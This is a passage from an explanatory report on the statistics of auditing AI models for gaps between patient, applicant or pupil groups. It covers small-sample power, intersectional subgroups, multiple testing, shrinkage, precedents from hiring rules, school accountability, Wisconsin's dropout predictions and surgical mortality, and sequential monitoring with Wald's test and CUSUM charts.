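If the model misses 4 of the 6 minority patients, the gap is barely significant (p is about 0.04), and with one fewer miss it would not be significant.

The test is also conservative. Because patient counts are whole numbers, its actual false-alarm rate here is about 2%, not 5%, which lowers its power to detect real gaps. If the model's true sensitivity is 80% in the majority group and 50% in the minority group, the test will find the gap in about one year out of four. The chance of detection approaches 80% only when the minority group's sensitivity is as low as 20%.

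The table gives the smallest gap that a two-sided test can detect in a year with 80% power, for hospitals of different sizes. In each hospital, a fifth of the patients belong to the minority group, and 8% of each group have the outcome. For the majority group, the model's accuracy is 90% and its sensitivity is 80%.

| Patients | Minority patients | Minority patients with the outcome | Accuracy gap | Sensitivity gap |
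|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 or 2 | about 32 points | none, however large |
| 400 | 80 | 6 | 14 points | about 60 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 16 | 8 points | about 40 points |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 3.3 points | 16 points |

Counting the wrong patients can make an audit seem able to detect smaller gaps than it can. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on artificial patient records with known disparities. It measured the gap between groups in sensitivity and the gap in the share of patients without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, and used the larger of the two. Its power table lists 8,000 patients per group as enough to detect a gap of 0.016, but gives only a 73% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05.

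The table's column of detectable gaps probably counts all patients, although only those with the outcome contribute to sensitivity. If one patient in six has the outcome, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.05 with 8,000 patients per group and about 0.20 with 500 per group, where the table gives 0.065.

When Roy and colleagues examined individual characteristics, they counted only patients with the outcome. The largest gap between age groups averaged 0.11 across 16 simulated diseases and was not statistically significant in any of them. But the smallest group had about 30 patients with the outcome, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more. They conclude that they could not tell from the audit whether the model had no age gap or the sample was too small to show one.

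### Intersections of groups

A model may work reasonably well for women and for ethnic minorities but badly for women from ethnic minorities. The hospital has about 40 such women a year, of whom about three have the outcome. If a quarter of the 40 are over 75, that group has only ten patients, and in most years one or none of them will have the outcome.

The number of groups also grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that n two-valued characteristics define 2ⁿ groups, so ten define 1,024. In their example for Europe, combining three two-valued characteristics with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities produces 2,592 groups.

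Even a much larger hospital would have very few patients in some groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew samples of 5,000 from the records of diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals. One sample included 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Race, age and gender defined 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten patients. Auditors often drop such groups or merge them into a category such as "other", and merging can hide a failure that affects only one of the merged groups.

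### False gaps and exaggerated ones

A hospital that tests many groups may also find gaps that do not exist. If it makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is usually somewhat lower when the groups share patients, such as women and women over 75, because the comparisons are then not independent.

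The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value has to be below 0.005. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, but real gaps become harder to detect. The hospital's chance of detecting a 14-point accuracy gap falls from 80% to about 50%, and the smallest gap it can reliably detect grows to nearly 20 points. In the sensitivity example, the gap would not be significant even if the model missed five of the six minority patients, because the p-value would be 0.006.

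The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is milder. It limits the expected share of false findings among the reported gaps, so the hospital loses less power but accepts that some of those gaps will be false. The hospital can also reduce the problem by choosing in advance the two or three groups where it has most reason to expect a failure.

Even when a gap is real, a significant result from a small sample will usually overstate it. Suppose the true accuracy gap between the hospital's groups is five points. The standard error is 4.3 points, so a measured gap has to be at least 1.96 × 4.3, or about 8.5 points, to be significant. A hospital that correctly measured the gap at five points would not report it. The hospital reports a gap only in years when chance makes it look larger, and the average reported gap is about 11 points, more than double the true one. If the hospital then retests the model,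 the gap will probably appear to shrink even if the vendor has done nothing.

Many audits report the difference between the highest and lowest group scores, which makes real gaps even harder to detect because chance alone can make that difference large. Suppose the hospital divides its 400 patients into ten groups of 40 and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. The highest and lowest measured accuracies will still differ by about 14 percentage points on average.

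Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summary measures of the differences between groups, including the average distance from the mean and the variance between groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups, with 1,000 runs for each setting. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the excess grew as the groups got smaller. A hospital that divides its patients into four age groups and 15 language groups could therefore conclude that its model has a bigger problem with language than with age, even if the true differences are the same.

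For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form. On average,

variance of measured scores = variance of true scores + average squared standard error.

The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. For the ten groups of 40, it is 0.09/40, or 0.00225, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. If the groups' results have about that much spread, the auditor has no evidence of real differences between them.

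Bootstrapping an interval around the corrected figure adds a second layer of sampling error, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much from each resampled result as from the original estimate. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the intervals from their method contained it more than 99% of the time. When the groups did differ, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for theirs.

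They also applied the method to a model that uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero, even though the test set had more than 14,000 people. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of them.

### Tests that adjust to group size

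Fixed limits on the size of a gap, such as the four-fifths rule in US hiring, are the same for a group of ten people as for a group of 10,000. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a test that accounts for group size. They apply it mainly to selection rates, the share of people who get a favourable prediction, and show that the same mathematics covers other measures.

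The auditor counts the favourable and unfavourable predictions in the group and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the ordinary bell-curve formula. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely, like the one Bowyer and colleagues use for a single score. The auditor then draws many pairs of rates from the updated distribution, one rate for the group and one for everyone else, and reports a gap if the middle 95% of the differences between paired rates excludes zero.

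In the sensitivity example, where the model misses 3 of the 6 minority patients and 5 of the 26 others, the Bayesian interval for the gap includes zero, which agrees with Fisher's test. The calculation also gives a probability of about 94% that the model misses minority patients more often, which a hospital may find more useful than "not significant". But the flat assumption treats sensitivities of 10% and 80% as equally likely beforehand. This is unrealistic for a model that works well elsewhere, and with only six minority patients, the assumption affects the answer.

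Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a model gives 90% of all people an unfavourable prediction, the test cannot show that it disadvantages a group of fewer than 35, even if every member gets an unfavourable prediction. Thirty-five people treated like everyone else would all get unfavourable predictions with probability 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction. The hospital's model leaves 85% of patients unflagged, so a group of 20 patients could not show that the model flags them too rarely, even if it flagged none of them.

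*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used a simulation to measure how the chance of detecting a gap depends on group size. The model's sensitivity was 85% in one very large reference group and 70% in the small groups. When a small group included about five people with the outcome, the test detected the 15-point gap 9% of the time. That rose to 52% with 30 such people and 95% with 120.

The hospital would need almost 19 years to see 120 minority patients with the outcome. Its chance of detecting a gap is lower than these figures suggest, because the simulated reference group was so large that it added almost no sampling error, while the hospital's majority group has only 26 patients with the outcome.

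In another experiment, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used records of 1,000 German loan applicants, half of them for testing. Each audit covered about 31 groups and corrected for multiple tests. The audits found an average of 0.3 significant gaps in sensitivity, so most found none. Because each group had so few people, this is weak evidence that the model treated the groups alike.

A deployer can improve its chance of detecting a gap by keeping more detail about each error. If a school records only whether an AI essay marker agrees with the teacher, it discards the size and direction of each disagreement. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing that uses both. The school sorts the essays by a characteristic such as the pupil's age, subtracts the average error from each of the marker's errors, and keeps a running total of the results. If the errors are unrelated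 to age, the total stays near zero. If the marker is too harsh on younger pupils, the total moves away from zero and turns back at the age where the harshness ends. The school therefore doesn't have to choose age bands beforehand.

Debelak simulated 500 essays with marks from 1 to 4. The marker's errors had a standard deviation of half a mark, and its average error differed by a quarter of a mark between two groups. The test detected this difference in 31.5% of runs when 50 essays came from the minority group, and in 90.8% when 100 did. In separate simulations without a difference, it wrongly detected one in 2% to 5% of runs, after a Bonferroni correction for five characteristics.

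These results are encouraging for a school with a few hundred essays, but they assume that errors are independent and that every essay has a reliable human mark. A significant result may also point to the wrong characteristic. In one simulation, boys and girls tended to choose different essay topics, and the marker was biased against one topic. The test almost always detected a problem but identified topic as the only cause in 66% of runs.

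### Borrowing information from other groups

An auditor can also estimate a small group's result partly from the results of other groups. This is called shrinkage, because it pulls each group's measured score towards the overall average, and pulls hardest on the groups with the fewest cases. In one common version, empirical Bayes, the estimate for a group is

estimate = m + w × (z − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

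where z is the group's measured score, m is the average across groups, σ is the standard error of the group's score and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores between groups. If the groups differ a lot or the group is large, w is close to 1 and the measured score hardly moves. If the group is tiny, w is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the average.

The model caught three of the six minority patients, so its measured sensitivity for them is 50%, compared with an average of 80%, and σ² is 0.8 × 0.2/6, or 0.027. If true sensitivities typically differ between groups by about 10 points, τ² is 0.01 and w is 0.27. The estimate is then 80 − 0.27 × 30, or about 72%, which reduces the gap from 30 points to eight.

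The 72% figure is the better guess if the minority group resembles the other groups, but it hides most of the failure if the model really does miss half of these patients. Six patients are too few for the hospital to tell which is true. The figure also depends heavily on τ, which the hospital would have to estimate from a handful of equally uncertain groups.

Herlihy and colleagues compared several versions of the idea on the diabetes records. They built a model that predicts readmission within 30 days and treated its performance on almost 74,000 admissions as its true performance. They then used samples of 5,000 admissions to estimate its performance in each of the 32 groups. Their own method fits a regression that predicts a group's score from its race, age and gender, clinical features such as earlier hospital visits, and a separate term for each combination. A penalty keeps these effects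 small unless the data support them.

This method was much more accurate on average than separate estimates for each group, as were empirical Bayes and an older form of shrinkage called the James–Stein estimator. The improvements were largest for groups of 25 patients or fewer.

The gain in certainty was smaller. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an ordinary interval by 20% takes about 56% more patients, so at best the regression would give the hospital as much certainty from its 80 minority patients as the ordinary method would from 125. Another method produced narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

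Even with 5,000 patients, Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in the share of readmitted patients that the model missed. They attribute this to the small numbers and warn against reading it as evidence of equal performance.

Regression also assumes that groups with a characteristic in common tend to have similar results. It estimates the score for elderly Hispanic women partly from other elderly patients, other Hispanic patients and other women. The penalty can therefore hide a failure that affects only elderly Hispanic women, which is the kind of failure that checking intersections is meant to find. An auditor who uses shrinkage should report the unadjusted score and the number of cases beside the adjusted score.

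### Groups too small to test

When a group is too small for any of these methods, the result depends on what the auditor presumes. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast two auditors who set a minimum standard that every group should reach. The optimist presumes that a model is fair and rejects it only if the whole plausible range for some group lies below the standard. The pessimist presumes that the model is unfair and accepts it only if the whole range for every group lies above the standard.

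Suppose the standard is a sensitivity of 80%. If a model catches three of six minority patients with the outcome, their formula gives a range of 17% to 83%. That range includes 80%, so the optimist would accept a model that missed half of these patients. The pessimist would reject even a model that caught all six, because a model with a true sensitivity of only 61% would do that 5% of the time. To satisfy the pessimist, the model would have to catch every one of at least 14 minority patients with the outcome, and the hospital would need more than two years to see that many.

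The choice of rule also affects whether deployers collect more data. Under the optimist's rule, a hospital with few minority cases is unlikely to find a problem, so it has little reason to collect more. The pessimist's rule gives it a reason, but could keep a useful model out of small hospitals for years. Himmelreich and colleagues also criticise measures that multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If a model is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the population, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which would pass a limit of 0.01.

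*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends labelling such groups "unresolved" and publishing the measured gap, its interval, the number of cases and the smallest gap the test could have detected. It also recommends evidence that does not depend on counting outcomes, such as which inputs the model uses and how they relate to group membership. For example, a hospital may learn more from discovering that a model relies on past healthcare spending, which can be low because patients had poor access to care, than from a seventh minority patient with the outcome. The hospital could also pool its minority cases with those of other hospitals that use the same model.

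## Earlier lessons from hiring, schools and surgery

Employers, schools and hospitals drew conclusions from small groups long before they bought AI models. US agencies have compared hiring rates between groups for nearly 50 years. States have rewarded and penalised schools for changes in test scores, and health officials have proposed judging hospitals by how many patients die after surgery. In all three fields, researchers later worked out how often chance alone could produce the results.

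### The four-fifths rule in hiring

An employer can compare a screening tool's selection rates between groups, but not its accuracy, because the employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Comparing selection rates uses every applicant and needs no data on job performance, but it cannot show whether the tool picks the right people.

US agencies have usually judged selection rates by the four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). If a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) give an example in which an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 74%, so the procedure fails. They object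 to using the ratio to measure an algorithm's fairness, partly because the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule.

With few applicants, hiring one more or one fewer person can determine whether an employer passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose 80 majority and 20 minority applicants apply, and the employer hires 40 of the majority applicants, or 50%. To pass, it must hire at least four-fifths of that rate, or 40%, of the minority applicants, which is eight people. If it hires seven, the minority hiring rate is 35%, only 70% of the majority rate, and the employer fails. Yet a gap at least this large would occur about 23% of the time if group membership had no effect on hiring.

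The problem is worse when an employer hires only a small share of its applicants. Suppose an employer uses a bought tool to rank 300 applicants a year, 60 of them from a minority group, and hires 20. A fair tool would lead to four minority hires on average, which would make the two groups' selection rates equal. With just one fewer, the ratio of the two rates drops to 71% and the employer fails the four-fifths rule.

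The employer could instead raise an alarm only if the difference is statistically significant. With these numbers, that happens only if it hires no minority applicants. The table compares the two checks for a fair tool and for one that gives minority applicants half the majority's chance of being hired.

| Check | Minority hires that raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the tool is fair | Chance of an alarm if the tool halves minority applicants' chances |
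|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | 3 or fewer | about 40% | about 83% |
| Significance test | 0 | 1% | 9% |

Neither check is much use to this employer. The four-fifths rule flags most unfair tools but also flags two in five fair ones, while the significance test almost never flags either kind.

Simulations have found both false alarms and missed differences. In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) drew majority and minority applicants from identical populations and put them through two selection stages. The four-fifths rule still often indicated adverse impact. In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared several significance tests and concluded that all were of limited value in small samples because they had low power to detect real differences. They advised against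 Fisher's exact test, which is conservative and so misses even more of these differences.

The federal regulation lets agencies disregard a shortfall that rests on few people and is not statistically significant. They may also consider results from a longer period, or from employers who used the same procedure in similar circumstances. For the employer with 20 hires a year, five years of data would cut the four-fifths rule's false-alarm rate from about 40% to 18%, and would give the significance test about a two-in-three chance of detecting a tool that halves minority applicants' chances. Pooling five years of data works only if the vendor leaves the tool unchanged throughout.

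The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The US Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its own rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, planned to rescind parts of them in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Constangy, in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), advises employers to keep comparing selection rates, because liability for disparate impact will not disappear with the guidelines.

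### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies the same ratio to AI tools. The law, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions without a recent bias audit by an independent auditor. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

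The combinations alone make 14 groups, so many employers have very few applicants in some of them. The department described the requirements to auditors in its *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Its rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary gives the reason and the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

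A percentage cutoff is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to analyze. With a 2% cutoff, the auditor has to calculate a ratio for a group of six among 300 applicants, even though one more selection would raise that group's rate by 17 points. The auditor could also leave out a group of 9,000 among 500,000 applicants, even though a group that size is large enough to reveal a small gap.

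The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data and explain where it came from, but the rules set no threshold for how much data is enough. Combined data give a more precise estimate of the tool's average performance but are less informative about any one employer, whose applicants and cut-off scores may differ from the rest.

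Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it, and outsiders cannot tell which tools they use. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 116. They report extensive difficulty finding the documents and extracting information from them.

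The city did little to check compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city has promised to do better, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

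### Yearly changes in school test scores

By 2002 nearly every US state held public schools accountable for pupils' test scores, and many of the largest states relied partly on year-to-year changes in those scores. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, showed that such changes reveal little. The median elementary school had only 69 pupils in each year group, so the 95% interval for its average reading or mathematics score ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools of that size.

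To separate lasting changes from temporary ones, Kane and Staiger looked at whether schools lost their gains the following year. Suppose a school's true performance never changes, and its scores in three successive years differ from it by random errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, each with variance σ². The first change in its score is e₂ − e₁ and the second is e₃ − e₂. A lucky second year raises the first change and lowers the second by the same amount, so the covariance of the two changes is −σ². Each change has variance 2σ², which gives

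correlation = −σ²/2σ² = −0.5.

If every change lasted, and one year's change did not affect the next, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade mathematics in North Carolina, it was −0.37. Dividing 0.37 by 0.5 gives the share of the variance in yearly changes that was temporary, 74%. In the smallest fifth of schools, the share was more than 80%.

Larger schools' scores were only somewhat more reliable. The largest fifth of schools had about four times as many pupils as the smallest fifth, which cuts the variance from sampling error by three-quarters. Temporary causes still accounted for more than 60% of the variance in their yearly changes. Some of these causes, such as a disruptive pupil or a dog barking outside during the test, affect a whole class or school at once. A bad flu season can similarly change a hospital's yearly accuracy figure, and the standard error formula leaves this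 variation out.

Scores in a single year were much more reliable than changes in scores. Temporary causes accounted for only 27% of the differences in average scores between the smallest schools, and 13% between the largest. But much of the lasting difference may come from the pupils each school admits, so a reliable score may not be a good measure of teaching.

States often rewarded schools for what was mostly noise. Each year North Carolina honoured the 25 schools whose pupils had gained the most. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won this award at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. Average gains hardly differed between small and large schools, but the smallest schools' results varied more, so they reached the extremes more often.

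The US Congress nearly made a similar mistake with the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, early versions of which would have penalised schools that did not improve every year. Kane and Staiger found that fewer than 2% of North Carolina's schools had improved in both reading and mathematics for five years running, even while the state's results were rising quickly. Legislators rewrote the bill after seeing an analysis of this kind, and the final Act let states average results over three years. Kane and Staiger also found that forecasts based on the best weighted average of past scores explained more than twice as much of the variation in later scores as forecasts based on a single year's score. In most cases, a simple average achieved more than half of that improvement.

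### Minimum group sizes

The No Child Left Behind Act also required schools to meet standards for each racial and ethnic group. To avoid judging a school by a handful of pupils, states set a minimum size for a group's results to count separately. In California's award programme, a group counted if it had more than 100 pupils, or more than 30 who made up at least 15% of the school.

A minimum of 30 pupils still leaves a lot of room for chance. If 60% of a group's pupils would pass a test in the long run, the 95% margin for 30 pupils is about 18 percentage points either way. Raising the minimum to 100 reduces the margin to about 10 points but leaves out more pupils. If 200 schools each had 25 pupils from the same group, California's rule would have left all 5,000 out of the group results that schools were held accountable for. The state could have measured their average performance precisely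 from its own records, but it would not have known which schools were failing them.

California's rule also penalised diverse schools. A school won an award only if the whole school and every group that counted improved enough, so each additional group was another chance to fail by bad luck. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, the most diverse were almost half as likely to win as those with a single group, even though their overall scores had risen slightly more. Kane and Staiger point out that a district could have nearly doubled its schools' chances by segregating pupils by race. A regulator that required an AI model to pass a separate test in every group would put hospitals with diverse patients at the same disadvantage.

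A minimum group size that counts all members can also mislead when the outcome is rare. The hospital's 80 minority patients would easily have counted as a group under California's rule, although only six of them have the outcome.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts whether each pupil will finish high school on time and labels the pupil's risk as low, moderate or high. Schools used predictions from a system the state had built, so they were in much the same position as a vendor's customers.

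*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils with what later happened. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The AUROC was 0.80, while earlier work on the system had estimated 0.86.

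They also found that the same score meant different things for different groups. Among White pupils with a score of about 0.35, meaning a predicted 35% chance of graduating on time, about 80% did so. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores of about 0.6. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were just as likely to graduate on time.

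The news organisation The Markup reported a different gap in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The state's own analysis had found that the rate of wrong warnings, about pupils who graduated on time, was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Both findings can be true because Black pupils in Wisconsin graduate on time less often, so more of them have scores low enough for a high-risk label, including many who go on to graduate.

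Could one school have discovered any of this? The system scored 225,000 pupils in about 1,000 schools, or about 225 per school, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015). Black pupils make up 9% of the state's public school pupils, according to The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), so an average school would have about 20 among its 225. At the state's graduation rates, about 15 of those 20 would graduate on time, as would about 190 of the other pupils.

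Suppose the system gives a high-risk label to 50% of the Black pupils who graduate and to 8% of the other graduates, a gap of 42 points. With only 15 Black graduates, Fisher's exact test would detect this gap more than 95% of the time. With the same number, the school would have about an even chance of detecting an 18-point gap.

The school could probably also confirm that the labels were informative. About 25 of its pupils would be labeled high-risk, and their graduation rate differs enough from that of low-risk pupils for the school to detect the difference more than 90% of the time. It would have much more trouble detecting that the system ranked pupils less well than expected. With about 22 pupils failing to graduate on time, a one-sided test would detect a fall in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.80 only about a third of the time. The school also couldn't compare how often White and non-White pupils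 with similar scores graduated, because it would have only a few non-White pupils at each level of risk.

These calculations are optimistic about both the mix of pupils in a school and the time needed to measure a gap. Perdomo and colleagues note that most Black and Hispanic pupils attend schools in the larger urban districts, so few schools resemble the state average. The Markup reports that 49% of pupils in Milwaukee's public schools are Black, compared with 6% in the nearby suburb of Waukesha. A school with two or three Black pupils could not measure the gap. The school would also have to wait four to seven years for the pupils to reach the end of high school, and because the state trained new models every year, it would no longer be using the model that had produced any gap it found.

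Even with the state's data, Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether the warnings helped. They compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a high-risk label, who were otherwise very similar. They estimated that the label raised the graduation rate by five percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of two points to a rise of 12. Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off for this comparison.

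Wisconsin's education department, DPI, withdrew the predictions on 12 October 2023, according to its notice. It told districts that it wanted to explore data tools that met schools' current needs. In the meantime, its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page advises districts to use local data to prevent dropouts.

### Death rates after surgery

In *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) asked whether hospitals perform enough operations for death rates to show patients and insurers which hospitals are dangerous places to have surgery. They studied seven operations for which experts had recommended death rates as a sign of quality. For each, they calculated how many cases a hospital would need to detect a death rate twice the national average, and then how many US hospitals had that many.

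| Operation | Cases needed to detect a doubled death rate | Share of hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 64 | 33% |
| Removal of part of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Children's heart surgery | 138 | 25% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 195 | 8% |
| Coronary artery bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | less than 1% |

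Most hospitals had enough cases only for bypass surgery. Dimick and colleagues concluded that hospitals do not perform the other six operations often enough for death rates to measure the quality of their care.

The one-sample formula for a fall in accuracy gives the same minimum numbers of cases. About 0.3% of hip replacement patients died, so detecting a doubled rate (p₀ = 0.003, p₁ = 0.006) takes about 2,670 cases. For craniotomy, with a death rate of 10.7%, the formula gives 64. At the national average rate, a hospital with the minimum number of cases would expect about seven or eight deaths for either operation. The number of expected deaths is therefore a better guide than the number of operations to whether a hospital has enough cases to detect a doubled rate.

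A hospital can apply the same reasoning to the patients its AI model misses. In the running example, the model misses about 20% of patients with the outcome. To detect a doubling to 40%, the hospital needs 29 patients with the outcome, about six of whom the model would normally miss. The hospital has 32 such patients a year, so it could detect a doubling within a year, but detecting one in the minority group would take almost five years.

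A hospital with no recorded deaths from an operation has often just performed it few times. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes a later study by Dimick and colleagues of hospitals that had recorded no deaths from a given operation. These hospitals had performed fewer operations than the others, and their later death rates were generally no lower. For pancreatic cancer surgery, their later death rate was 11.2%, compared with 8.7% elsewhere. A hospital with a true death rate of 8.7% has about a 16% chance of recording no deaths in 20 operations.

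## Checking repeatedly as cases arrive

A hospital that tests its model once a year may go on using a failing model for months. Labels arrive throughout the year, so the hospital could test more often, but every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Clinical trials have the same problem, because doctors want to stop a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) considered a trial of two equally good treatments in which researchers repeatedly test all the data collected so far at the usual 5% level. The table gives the chance that at least one of these tests shows a significant difference.

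| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

A hospital that keeps testing its model indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Testing the accumulated cases ten times produces fewer false alarms than ten independent tests, because each test reuses the earlier cases. But a hospital that tests after every 80 patients still has about a 14% chance of a false alarm by the end of the year. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, puts the chance at about 19% for five interim analyses, but Pocock's table gives that figure for ten.

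Researchers can restore the 5% rate by fixing the number of looks in advance and using stricter thresholds, called group-sequential limits, for each test. Pocock's limit is a p-value of 0.0158 at each of five looks, or 0.0106 at each of ten. Pocock applied the five-look limit to a lymphoma trial. By the last look, tumours had shrunk in 53% of one group and 34% of the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a single test, but because there were five looks, Pocock judged the result "interesting but inconclusive".

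Pocock's limits are equally strict at every look. O'Brien–Fleming limits, the other common choice, start out very strict and relax as data accumulate. With five looks, Pocock's limits raise the largest number of cases the trial might need by about 23%, compared with about 3% for O'Brien–Fleming limits. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found a similarly small increase in simulations, where one early look with O'Brien–Fleming limits raised the maximum from 500 cases per group to at most 519. Both kinds of limit need a planned last look, so they suit a trial period, such as the first year of a contract, better than monitoring with no end date.

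### A test that stops when it has enough evidence

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which users can check after every case. It was first used in factory quality control. Statisticians later showed that a version of it could have flagged Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered patients, well before anyone identified him.

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its model's error rate is still 10% or has risen to 15%. After each case, it works out how much more likely the result is at 15% than at 10%. A wrong answer is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as likely, and a right answer is 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives the evidence from all the cases so far. It is easier to add their logarithms, so each case gets a score:

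- wrong answer: ln 1.5 = +0.405
- right answer: ln 0.944 = −0.057

The hospital keeps a running total and compares it with two limits. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, these are

upper limit = ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77

lower limit = ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.

If the total reaches the upper limit, the results are 16 times as likely at a 15% error rate as at 10%, and the hospital concludes that the error rate has risen. If the total reaches the lower limit, the hospital concludes that the rate has not risen. Otherwise it waits for the next case. After 100 cases, for example, the hospital would conclude that the rate had risen if there were 19 or more errors, and that it had not if there were eight or fewer. With any number in between, it would wait for the next case.

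The average length of the test follows from the average score per case. If the error rate is 15%, that is 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 = 0.0122. The test then ends at the upper limit 80% of the time and at the lower limit 20% of the time, so the average final total is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91. Dividing gives

1.91/0.0122 = 156 cases.

If the error rate is still 10%, the same method gives an average of about 123 cases. The fixed test needs about 250 either way, so the hospital would typically have its answer in about five months instead of seven or eight. The true averages are slightly higher, by about ten cases if the rate has risen, because the total usually overshoots the limit slightly. An individual test can run well beyond 250 cases. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same false-alarm and miss rates needs fewer cases on average at either of these two error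 rates.

### From a test to a monitor

Wald's test assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout, but a model may work well for a year and then fail. If the hospital kept adding scores, the total would fall by about 0.011 per case while the model worked, reaching about −4.4 after 400 cases. If the error rate then rose to 15%, the total would rise by 0.0122 per case and take nearly 600 cases to get from −4.4 to 2.77.

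A CUSUM chart avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score).

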